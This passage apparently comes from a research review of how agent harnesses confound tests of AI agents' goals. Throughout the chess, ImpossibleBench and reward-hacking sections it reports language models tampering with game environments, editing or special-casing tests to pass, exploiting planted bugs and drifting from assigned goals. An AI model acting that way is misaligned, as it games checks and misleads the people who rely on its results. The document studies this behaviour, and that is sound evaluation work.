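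Suppose an experimenter announces that one of the ships is a hospital ship and that hitting it loses the game. The planner cannot take in the announcement, so it continues to hunt for every ship. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this could count as a goal failure, because the agent competently pursues the wrong objective. But the developers chose that objective, not the model. In the version with model adjustments, a game that used all 40 shots and the average number of questions would include only about two model calls. In those calls, the model could adjust the planner's settings but not replace its scoring rule, so it could do very little to avoid hitting the hospital ship.

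The lever game shows how much evidence a fixed planner can destroy. In that invented example, with the announcement still in view, a model chooses the key with probability 0.9 if it wants the key and 0.1 if it wants the exit. Now suppose the model makes the choice with probability $q$, and otherwise a planner with the old rule always chooses the key. For a model with goal $g$, which chooses the key with probability $p_g$,

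$$P(\text{seeks key}\mid g)=q\,p_g+(1-q).$$

If the model makes every choice, seeking the key favours "wants the key" by 9 to 1. If it makes half the choices, the ratio drops to 1.7 to 1. At $q=0.043$, the rate of model calls in the Battleship experiment, the ratio is 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The experimenter can fix this by recording whether the model or the planner made each choice and looking only at the model's choices. The ratio is then 9 to 1 again, though with far fewer observations.

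In many agents, the model determines part of a choice and code determines the rest. With a pathfinder, for example, the model supplies a destination and the code computes the steps, so only the destination is evidence about the model. If the model outputs a different door as the destination after the experimenter moves the exit, that change came from the model.

A planner the model wrote is a harder case, because its objective does come from the model. But the objective may reflect a belief about how to win rather than something the model values for its own sake. If the planner searches for a route to the key, the reason may be that the model thinks the key still opens the door. The experimenter could correct the door rule in the simulator and tell the model. A model that wants the exit should then rewrite the planner to head for the lever. If it leaves the key as the target, that is better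 evidence that it wants the key, although it may also have failed to notice that the planner needed changing.

### When more tools make an agent worse

Extra tools can make an agent perform worse, even though it can ignore the ones it does not need. Faisal reports that hand-crafted tools hurt the model in the Duck harness, and that the model did better when it improvised its own code. Another prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 harness could generate and compare several candidate moves, but its best run had all of this switched off.

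Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, studied the effect more systematically, using office and computer tasks rather than games. They enlarged a harness in stages without changing the model or the tasks. In separate experiments, they added tools, skills (written procedures), or specialist helper agents. They never removed anything a task needed. At each stage, they tested a new agent, with no memory of earlier agents, on both old and new tasks.

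As the harness grew, the agents failed some tasks they had previously solved. Ke and colleagues give two sets of figures for these losses. Their overview lists drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents, while their closing comparison lists the largest losses as 5.3%, 4.0% and 34.7%. Helper agents had by far the largest losses in both sets. The 34.7% figure needs some caution because it seems to come from a set on which the agent originally solved only about 3 of 63 tasks, so a loss of that size could amount to a single task.

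On 454 office tasks, an agent with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2%, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools each task was supposed to need. It also used almost three times as many tokens. Some of the extra tools evidently gave the agent useful alternatives, even though the larger harness made it less reliable on other tasks.

When a lead agent was given new helper agents and then failed a task it had solved before, it had often stopped calling a helper that took part in the earlier success. It was less common for the lead agent to get distracted and send work to irrelevant new helpers. Similarly, a game agent might stop consulting its map after the harness gains three new tools, and an observer could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in the destination.

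An experimenter can cause this problem by accident. To replace a key with a lever, for example, the experimenter may have to add a "pull lever" tool. The agent then faces a new rule and a larger set of tools at once, and worse play could come from either. Adding the same tool to the unchanged game, where the lever does nothing, would give a fairer comparison.

Agents can create a similar problem by writing their own tools. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs by Wang and colleagues, the two models wrote or revised tools about 11 and 20 times per game, many of them for a particular level. By the time a rule changes, the agent's harness differs from the one it started with, and some of its tools may have the old rule built in. The experimenter can save the agent's files just before the change and start the continuations with and without the change from that copy. Deleting the old tools in a further run would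 show whether the agent goes back to the key because of its code.

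## Retries, resets and limits on steps or time

Harnesses differ in how many attempts an agent gets at a changed game, which may be one or twenty, and in how many steps or minutes each attempt can last. These settings affect how often the agent succeeds and which of its actions an observer sees.

### Four kinds of retry

Developers use the word "retry" for four quite different things.

| Kind of retry | What happens | What the agent carries over | What the score hides |
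|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing an invalid reply | The harness rejects a reply it can't use and asks again, while the game stands still | Its whole context, often with an error message added | Illegal moves, and any hints in the error messages |
| Resetting a level | The level returns to its starting state | Usually its history, notes and code, unless the harness clears them | Failed attempts and practice |
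| Keeping the best of several attempts | The agent plays the game several times and the experimenter reports the highest score | Usually nothing | The number of attempts and what happened in the others |
| Looping until a checker is satisfied | The agent revises its work until a program accepts it or it reaches a cap | Its work so far and the checker's feedback | Rejected versions, and how much the feedback helped |

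An error message can reveal a rule change. Suppose the agent tries the key in a door that now opens with a lever, and the harness treats this as an illegal move. The agent learns about the lever if the harness replies with a list of legal moves, but may keep trying the key if the harness only asks for another move. The published prompts in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of engineering code, include the messages that its harnesses send after rejected actions. Readers of a perturbation test would need the same information about its harness.

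A reset restores the level, but the agent may know much more than it did before. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model's programs, notes and recorded moves all persist from one level to the next, and a plan can begin with a reset. *Algebraic World Model*, another 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, reports a score of 99.9 on the public games with Claude Opus 5, using 43% as many actions as the human baseline. The action count covers only "certified" play. In 22 of the 25 games, the certified clears came after uncertified sessions in the same run, whereas the human baseline comes from people playing for the first time.

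The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly warns that Kepler, a harness that scored 100 on every public game, got those scores in final replays after development on the same games. An agent can also learn from another model's attempts. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced. In a perturbation test, practice of this kind would let the agent discover the change before the scored run.

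Checker loops vary greatly in how many attempts they allow. One harness in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* pairs a coder with a tester and allows up to 50 candidate versions, so a result reported only as "passed" could mean success on the first version or the fiftieth. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) allows only three submissions to its hidden tests.

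Without a checker to stop it, an agent has to judge for itself when it has finished. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved coding agents' code after every step and tested each version afterwards, so the agents never saw the results. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the code was correct. The agents spent most of those steps checking their work and exploring the files. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong one. A game agent may wander off after doing what the experimenter intended because it doesn't know it has finished, rather than because it has another goal.

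### Keeping the best of several attempts

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.3 in the normal game and 0.1 in the changed one.

| Attempts ($k$) | Normal game | Changed game | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
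| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 19.0% | 32.0 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 41.0% | 42.2 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.1% | 32.0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 87.8% | 12.1 |

The agent is the same in every row. With five attempts the change seems to do twice as much damage as with one, and with twenty attempts the agent looks fairly robust. An experimenter who knows $k$ can solve the formula for $p$, but this works badly when the success rate is near 100%. At $k=20$, a hundred results from the normal game would probably not include any failures.

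The assumption that attempts are independent fails if the agent remembers earlier attempts or if the harness replays the same random events. The formula can also be wrong when applied to an average over many games. For example, if an agent always solves 30% of the normal levels and 10% of the changed ones, and never solves the rest, the gap stays at 20 points however often it tries.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) illustrates how far off the formula can be. Coding agents attempted each task twice, with no memory of the other attempt. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness, about half of single runs passed, so the formula predicts at least one pass on 75% of tasks. The actual figure was 57.7%, probably because some tasks were easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, so a second attempt seldom changed the result.

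Keeping only the best attempt also discards evidence about the agent's goal. In the lever game, with the announcement in view, a single attempt in which the agent pulls the lever instead of going for the key favours "wants the exit" over "wants the key" by 9 to 1. If the harness runs five independent attempts and keeps one with a lever pull whenever there is one, the evidence is weaker. An agent that wants the key pulls the lever on only 10% of attempts, but it will do so at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. An agent that wants the exit almost always will. The ratio therefore falls to about 2.4 to 1, because the observer doesn't see the attempts in which the agent went for the key.

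### Schema's rule for running games again

Schema's developers used a more selective version of this when they announced it in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80, Claude Fable 5 played the game again, and the higher score counted. The same rule applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, except that Sol replayed the game itself, with its reasoning effort raised from extra high to maximum. The announcement, as quoted by Hacker News commenter westurner, gave scores of 99% for the Claude pair and 95.35% for Sol.

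The later paper by Zeng and colleagues reports each model's scores separately, which lets readers estimate the rule's effect. Opus 4.8 scored 86.1 by itself, with six games below 80. Replacing those six scores with Fable 5's would raise the mean to 96.8. Sol scored below 80 on three games, and the rule would raise its mean from 91.8 to 95.7. Fable 5 scored 99.2 without the rule, so the harness can reach such a score with one model, but readers could not have known this from the July figure.

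A rule like this would be a serious problem in a perturbation test, because it gives more extra attempts to whichever version of the game the agent fails more often. With the success rates in the table above, a harness that reruns failures would use the second model in 70% of normal games and 90% of changed ones, so the comparison would be partly between two models.

Even without a rerun rule, a single result may be unusually good or bad. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In the basic harness at medium effort, the model won 11 games in the main comparison but averaged 8.7 wins over three runs.

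### When time runs out

The best evidence on time limits comes from coding rather than games. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and compared Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with Terminus-2, a common baseline harness that works with many models. In an earlier abstract of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that switching from Codex to Terminus-2 with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points, and that a larger budget closed the gap.

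The full paper's claim is slightly more cautious. When the time limit was up to 32 times as long, GPT-5.4's gap of about 20 points closed, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from about 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Under the normal limits, more than half of all failed runs had run out of time, and the share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

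A comparison between harnesses can be unfair even if they all have the same time limit. In one set of runs in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), another coding study, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses because of how Claude Code interacted with the server's cache. The experimenters therefore gave it twice as much time.

A run that reaches the limit may already have succeeded. In Arjmandi's coding experiments, the harness cancelled any run still going after 1,200 seconds, and a separate program tested the code the agent had left. Of 81 cancelled runs, 22 (27%) passed. The records don't show how long the correct code had been there. The step-by-step method in *Termination Lag* could have measured this. On Terminal-Bench, a smaller share of timed-out runs passed (11.8%).

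The way runs that time out are scored can reverse a comparison. Opus 4.8 passed 80 of 160 runs in deepagents, a harness that works with several companies' models, and 78 in Anthropic's own harness. Eleven of the 80 had timed out, compared with none of the 78. Counting every timeout as a failure, as an early design document had specified, would have put deepagents behind by 78 to 69. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from scratch, gives a zero to any run that reaches the limit, stops early, never submits, or has its tests interrupted, so the score doesn't show which of these happened.

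### Early stops and blind retries

Stopping a perturbation test early can make an agent look indifferent to the goal. In the corridor level, the experimenter moves the coin from the right-hand end to the bottom of a side passage, and the direct route to it takes 11 moves. An agent that is pursuing the coin but has an outdated map takes 21 moves, walking 10 squares to the end, 5 back to the opening and 6 down. If the limit is 12 moves, the run ends when the agent has taken only two steps back. Its final position, past the opening and near the right-hand wall, makes it look much like the CoinRun agents that had learned to go right.

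Using the same limit in both versions of the game does not solve this problem. The agent often needs longer in the changed version, because it has to notice the change and find another way, so the limit cuts off more runs there.

Blind retries, which repeat an attempt without telling the agent that the last one failed, can look like persistence. Suppose that each time the agent fails with the key, the harness clears its history and reloads a saved game from after the lever announcement, so the agent can no longer read the announcement. The agent goes for the key five times. Under these conditions, an agent that wants the exit would also seek the key 85% of the time on each attempt, so the five attempts together favor the conclusion that the agent wants the key by only 1.3 to 1. An observer who thinks the agent could still read the announcement would instead multiply five ratios of 9 to 1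 and get about 59,000 to 1.

Something similar happens when a harness carries out a long plan without checking it. Zeng and colleagues removed the part of Schema that stops a plan when the game behaves unexpectedly. In one level, the agent assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. The first move of a 43-move plan showed that this was wrong, but the harness carried out the other 42 anyway, including a return to an empty station, until the energy ran out. The model made no decisions after that first move, although someone watching might have thought the agent was attached to the station.

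A harness can also hide persistence. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a coding-agent harness that responds to repeated or stalled work and shortens old tool results. With a small context window and 480 seconds per attempt, it raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The experiment changed both features at once, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. If a game harness interrupted repeated trips to the key, the agent might seem more willing to give up the key than it would be without the interruptions.

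### What to record

The first attempt should be the main result, because the agent has not yet had a chance to learn from failing in the changed game. The experimenter should still record every later attempt, along with the model, its settings, and any notes, code or error messages that carried over. This information affects how later attempts are interpreted. For example, a second trip to the key is much more informative if the agent knew that the first had failed.

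Experimenters also need to record why each attempt stopped: the agent won, lost, chose to stop, reached a limit on steps, time or tokens, or met a software failure. Arjmandi separates completed runs, timeouts, agent errors and infrastructure failures, and reruns only the infrastructure failures, at most twice. A rule like this is reasonable if the experimenter fixes it in advance and applies it to both versions of the game. Dropping unfinished runs is riskier. When Arjmandi's study paused partway through, the four strongest combinations of model and harness had solve rates about 5 points higher than at the end, perhaps because slow runs were still missing.

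Runs that stop before the agent has shown a preference should count as undecided. Suppose that in 100 first runs the agent goes to the lever 40 times, goes to the key 30 times, and reaches the step or time limit before going to either in the other 30. Without the limit, it would have chosen the lever in between 40% and 70% of runs. Continuing some of the undecided runs from a saved copy, with the agent's memory intact and a longer limit, would narrow this range.

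## System prompts and stated goals

A harness's memory, tools and limits affect how an agent pursues a goal. The system prompt can also state the goal, so an agent that reaches the exit after every change to the game may only be following its instructions.

### Four kinds of wording

A system prompt does much besides stating a goal. The examples here come from the invented game where a lever replaces a key.

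| Kind of wording | Example | What it can change | How it can mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Reach the exit." | What the agent tries to achieve | The model gets credit for a goal that came from the prompt |
| Effort | "Win at all costs." | How long the agent tries and what it will risk | Extra persistence looks like a stronger attachment |
| Strategy hint | "Keys usually open doors." | What the agent believes about the way to the goal | Following an outdated hint looks like wanting the key |
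| Limits on means | "Use only the game's controls." | Which ways to the goal the agent may use | Avoiding a forbidden route looks like indifference to the goal |

The note-taking instruction in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness belongs with the strategy hints. Some sentences fit more than one row. For example, "win at all costs" could call for effort or permit breaking the rules, and these readings lead to very different play.

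### Chess against an engine that is too strong

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. The harness let the models run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could interfere with it. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 interfered in a substantial fraction of trials without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason privately before they reply, tried to interfere only after a hint that normal play would fail.

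That hint left the objective of winning unchanged but gave the models a belief about chess that the reasoning models may have reached by themselves. An observer who compared the two groups without the hint might have concluded that they had different values, when part of the difference was in what they expected to work.

A later rerun used Palisade's harness and changed only a sentence at the end of the prompt. The percentages are the share of runs in which the model tampered with the game or tried to.

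| Added sentence | o3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 16% |
| A request to win at all costs | 76% | 41% |
| A request not to cheat | 12% | 0% |
| A request not to modify the board | 25% | 4% |
| A request not to manipulate the environment | 16% | 2% |

The request to win at all costs hardly affected o3, which already tampered in most runs, but it more than doubled o1-preview's rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never tampered under any wording, so the effect of the prompt depended on the model. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model classified the runs, and it put many more of o3's runs in a middle category of plans and hints that came to nothing.

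These results concern how an agent pursues its goal. Tampering is one way to try to win, and a model that tampers may be following its stated objective more literally than its developers wanted.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, which is close to a perturbation test for coding agents. Normally, a program that meets its written specification also passes its tests, so success does not show whether the agent was trying to meet the specification or pass the tests. They changed the tests to contradict the specification, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a second, incompatible one. An agent could then pass only by violating the specification, and the share of tasks it passed was its cheating rate. The benchmark used 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, each changed in both ways.

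On the short problems with incompatible tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, and the next dropped the request to pass them. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt. The strictest asked the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape its code around the tests. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference, so a test that measured only success would have missed the prompt's effect.

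"Cheating" is a slightly unfair word for what the model did with the loosest prompt, because that prompt told it to do two incompatible things and it did one of them. The results with the second prompt are better evidence of a tendency in the models, because they kept trying to pass the tests after the request to do so was removed.

The table shows how much several changes mattered with incompatible tests. The looser prompt for the software repairs resembled the second of the four prompts, and the stricter one was adapted from the strictest of the four.

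| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt in place of a loose one | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt in place of a looser one | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt in place of a looser one | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A working option to stop | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
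| A working option to stop | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | Software repairs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The strict prompt already included an instruction to stop if a test was flawed, but the harness made the agent complete a fixed number of turns. An agent that stopped and explained the problem received another failure message. When the agent could end the run by including a short phrase in its reply, GPT-5's cheating fell by 45 percentage points. Some of the apparent disobedience therefore came from a control loop that gave the agent no way to obey. This can't be the whole explanation, because the option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

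Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered performance on the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, which was Claude Opus 4.1's most common way of cheating. Models could still write code that recognized particular tests. On the software repairs, agents also cheated more in a harness with more tools.

### Newer models

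In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They gave the models a simulated file system that contained the solution and a deliberate bug in the game's code. They then varied the limits in the prompt separately from the pressure to win. The limits ranged from the bare rules to an explicit ban on exploits, and the pressure ranged from a plain request to win to a threat that the model would be replaced if it failed. Each level had three paraphrases, which makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result.

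Stricter limits lowered the rate of exploits in all five models, though not to zero. The threats made little difference, and Claude and Gemini used exploits less under more pressure. o1-preview responded in the opposite way when asked to win at all costs. Perhaps newer models interpret such threats as a sign that they are being tested, or perhaps "at all costs" affected o1-preview because it seemed to lift the rules, which a threat does not do.

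Opening the file with the solution counted as an exploit, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent might open it out of curiosity. They also found that exploits became more common as the games got harder. This matters for perturbation tests, because a rule change often makes a game harder. An agent may play honestly before the change and look up the answer after it, with the goal of winning throughout. (Zhong and colleagues found the reverse in software repairs, where models cheated more on the tasks that had been easier in their original form.)

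Bans also helped in other studies, but the size of the effect varied widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested eight settings, from customer service to coding. Naming the exact exploit and forbidding it lowered the rate of specification gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. In one setting, where an agent could reach its sales quota by recording invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero, but it fell much less in the coding settings. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which hides shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate of shortcut use by only about 6 percentage points from a base above 50%.

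Anthropic's tests with impossible coding tasks give the clearest sign that newer models differ in how they respond to a ban on reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of those evaluations, lists hacking rates for Claude Opus 4.6 of 45% with no special prompt and 37.5% with a prompt that forbids it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 37.5% and 20%. The technology site All Things How gives 45% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 therefore have the same rate without the ban but differ by 25 points with it, and an experimenter who used only one prompt would not see that the ban affects them differently. A ban can also backfire. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the ban on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

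*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight recent models on twenty coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models have overcome the cheating that early users reported. That may be true of ordinary work, but a few months earlier the cheating rate on impossible tasks was 45%. The most likely explanation is that models cheat much less when they can find an honest solution.

### A trading agent under pressure

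In the chess and coding studies, the objective mostly stayed the same while the limits varied. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. The agent managed investments for a fictional fund, and its system prompt set a goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Fast-growing stocks had high emissions and slow-growing ones had low emissions, so the agent could not achieve both goals.

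The agent could buy and sell at each step, which represented a quarter of a year. Under pressure, it also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For instance, an agent whose goal was to reduce emissions might hear from a pension fund about retirees who were losing money. None of the messages directly instructed the agent to change its goal.

Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ the same share in a baseline run without pressure. The drift score for actions is

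$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with two prompts. The weak prompt only stated the goal. The strong prompt also called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to spend the whole budget on it and ignore the other consideration. With the weak prompt and 30 steps of pressure, drift reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. The strong prompt nearly eliminated drift.

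The high scores for the weak prompt probably overstate the effect of pressure. All the baseline runs used the strong prompt, so the comparison changed both the prompt's wording and the pressure. An agent with the weak prompt might have bought some low-emission stocks even without the emails, because it was told to maximize profit but not that emissions were irrelevant. A baseline with the weak prompt would have separated the two effects.

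In a harder version, the agent first had a temporary goal of maximizing profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to switch to minimizing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. Most models failed to sell more often than they bought the wrong stocks.

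To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier turns, and that distance from the system prompt mattered less. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

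### What the trading agents gave as their goal

At the end of each run with a temporary goal, the experimenters asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following. A language model classified each answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal, or a mixture of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the assigned goal. GPT-4o mini stated a different goal or a mixture in a large majority of runs that combined the switch with pressure. Across models, the answers generally matched the drift scores.

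The match between the agent's stated goal and its trades is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent was asked about its goal after the whole record of those trades. The model could have answered by describing the record, as an outside observer could, so the answer does not independently confirm the behaviour. It would help to ask the same question in a copy of the run halfway through. If the stated goal changed before the trades did, the answer would be more than a description of past trades.

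An agent can drift from its goal without forgetting it. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku accurately described both phases of its instructions, including the duty to ignore growth in the second, and then stated that it was now choosing stocks purely for growth. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two types: the agent loses track of what its goal refers to, or the goal is missing from later contexts. Haiku's answer fits neither, because the model could still state the goal but no longer acted on it. Repeating the instruction works well as a check for lost memories, but it might have done little here.

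### Drift in 2026

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a strengthened version of the strong prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, the new models showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal.

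GPT-5 mini did so reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without this detail, it often kept some of the wrong stocks. The model may just have interpreted the task differently, though an observer could have called this drift.

Another experiment put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. Describing a model as following instructions is therefore incomplete without saying whose instructions it puts first.

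Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for preferences that remain when the instructions are reversed. The system prompt gave their coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as the usefulness of data over privacy. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. Saebo and colleagues then reversed both the rule and the comments, giving four conditions for each pair of values. If an agent only follows instructions, it should break both rules about equally often.

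Models often broke a system prompt rule under pressure from comments that favored the opposite. When the rule was to export full user records, GPT-5 mini followed it without pressure but broke it almost every time when comments favored protecting privacy. With the opposite rule and opposite comments, it almost never broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke the rule more often when the comments favored privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. In a test of efficiency against security, GPT-5 mini had no violations at the start but had violations in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks.

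These asymmetries seem to come from values the models already had. But some comments announced legal requirements that took effect immediately, so an agent might have broken the original rule because it believed its employer's instructions had changed. The comments on one side may also have been more persuasive. Arike and colleagues had the same doubt about their own finding that agents drifted more from a profit goal than from an emissions goal.

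### Whether a prompted goal is the model's own

The same model pursues profit with one system prompt and lower emissions with another, and an experimenter can switch the goal by editing a sentence. This might suggest that the goal belongs to the prompt rather than to the model.

The natural reply is that the driver still has a stable disposition to take passengers where they ask to go. Similarly, a prompt is only text, and something in the model has to turn it into hundreds of suitable actions. On this view, the experimenter should credit the model with the general goal of doing what the prompt asks, and attribute the specific goal of making a profit to the prompt. This attribution can be used to make predictions, though it doesn't settle whose goal profit is in any deeper sense.

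There is good evidence that training affects what a model does with the same prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the later version exploited flaws in its instructions 32% to 170% more often. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models with an extra sentence in the prompt suggesting that the tests would pass, and they learned to exploit a loophole almost every time. Nearly all of the cheating stopped when the sentence was removed. The paper describes the behaviour as conditioned on the prompt rather than deeply internalized. But the models learned to respond to that sentence during training, so a behaviour can depend on the prompt and still reveal something lasting about the model.

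The experimenter must state a goal that the model would not otherwise pursue in order to distinguish a model that follows instructions from one with its own goal. In the lever game, with the announcement in view, suppose that one model follows whatever goal the prompt states and another pursues the exit regardless. If the prompt contains "reach the exit", both pull the lever with probability 0.9, so the result cannot distinguish them. If the prompt contains "collect the key", the first model pulls the lever with probability 0.1 and the second still pulls it with probability 0.9. A single lever pull then favours the hypothesis that the model pursues the exit regardless by 9 to 1.

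Real models may fall between these extremes. Let $f$ be the probability that the stated goal determines the model's choice, and suppose that otherwise it acts as if it wanted the exit. Then

$$P(\text{seeks key}\mid\text{told to collect key})=0.9f+0.1(1-f).$$

If the agent goes for the key in 70% of runs, $f$ is 0.75. The estimate assumes that the key is as easy to reach as the lever, because otherwise some capability failures would count as disobedience.

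A third possibility is that the word "key" triggers a habit and the model isn't pursuing a goal at all. Further changes to the game can test for this.

| Change | Follows stated goals | Wants the exit regardless | Has a habit triggered by the word "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated goal changes from the exit to the key | Switches to the key | Still pulls the lever | Switches to the key |
| The key moves behind a wall | Finds a way round | Still pulls the lever | May go to the usual place |
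| The key becomes a "stone" in the game and the prompt | Collects the stone | Still pulls the lever | Loses interest |
| The stated goal is to stand on an ordinary blue square | Stands on the square | Still pulls the lever | Has no reason to go there |
| The prompt states no goal | No firm prediction | Still pulls the lever | Depends on other mentions of the key |

The last row is a natural control, but it is hard to interpret. A model without a stated goal may look for the exit because players of such games usually do, and so act as if it had been told to. The blue square is more informative, since neither the conventions of the game nor an association with keys would lead the agent there. If the agent stands on the square, and continues to do so when the experimenter moves the square and rewords the instruction, that is fairly strong evidence that it tends to follow stated goals in general.

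## How much of the variation comes from the harness

Changing one part of a harness can move a result by tens of percentage points in an experiment designed to show such an effect. Other studies swap whole harnesses and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the harness. Their estimates range from most of it to less than 1%. Nearly all of these studies measure success at coding, office work or answering questions, and none measures an agent's goals in a game.

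### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose several models attempt the same tasks in several harnesses, more than once. The score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on task $t$ in run $r$ is a sum of parts:

$$y_{mhtr}=\mu+M_m+H_h+T_t+(MH)_{mh}+(MT)_{mt}+(HT)_{ht}+(MHT)_{mht}+\varepsilon_{mhtr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores. $M_m$ is how many points model $m$'s average lies above or below $\mu$, and $H_h$ and $T_t$ are defined the same way for the harness and the task. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(MH)_{mh}$ is positive if model $m$ does better in harness $h$ than expected from the two averages. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, the variation between identical runs. It can be substantial. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged coding agent differed by up to 6 points.

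The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from $\mu$. If every model attempts every task in every harness equally often, the variances of the parts add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a share of it.

The interactions are easy to overlook, as this invented example shows.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
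| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both models have the same average score, and so do both harnesses, so $M$ and $H$ are zero throughout. Each score is 10 points from the mean, so the variance is 100, all of it from the interaction between model and harness. Model A leads by 20 points in harness 1 but trails by 20 in harness 2, which is a rank reversal.

Researchers have to decide where to count the interaction. Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical agents, add it to the harness's share, which would bring that share to 100% in this example. Adding it to the model's share would be just as reasonable, and would bring the model's share to 100% instead.

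### Studies that find large harness effects

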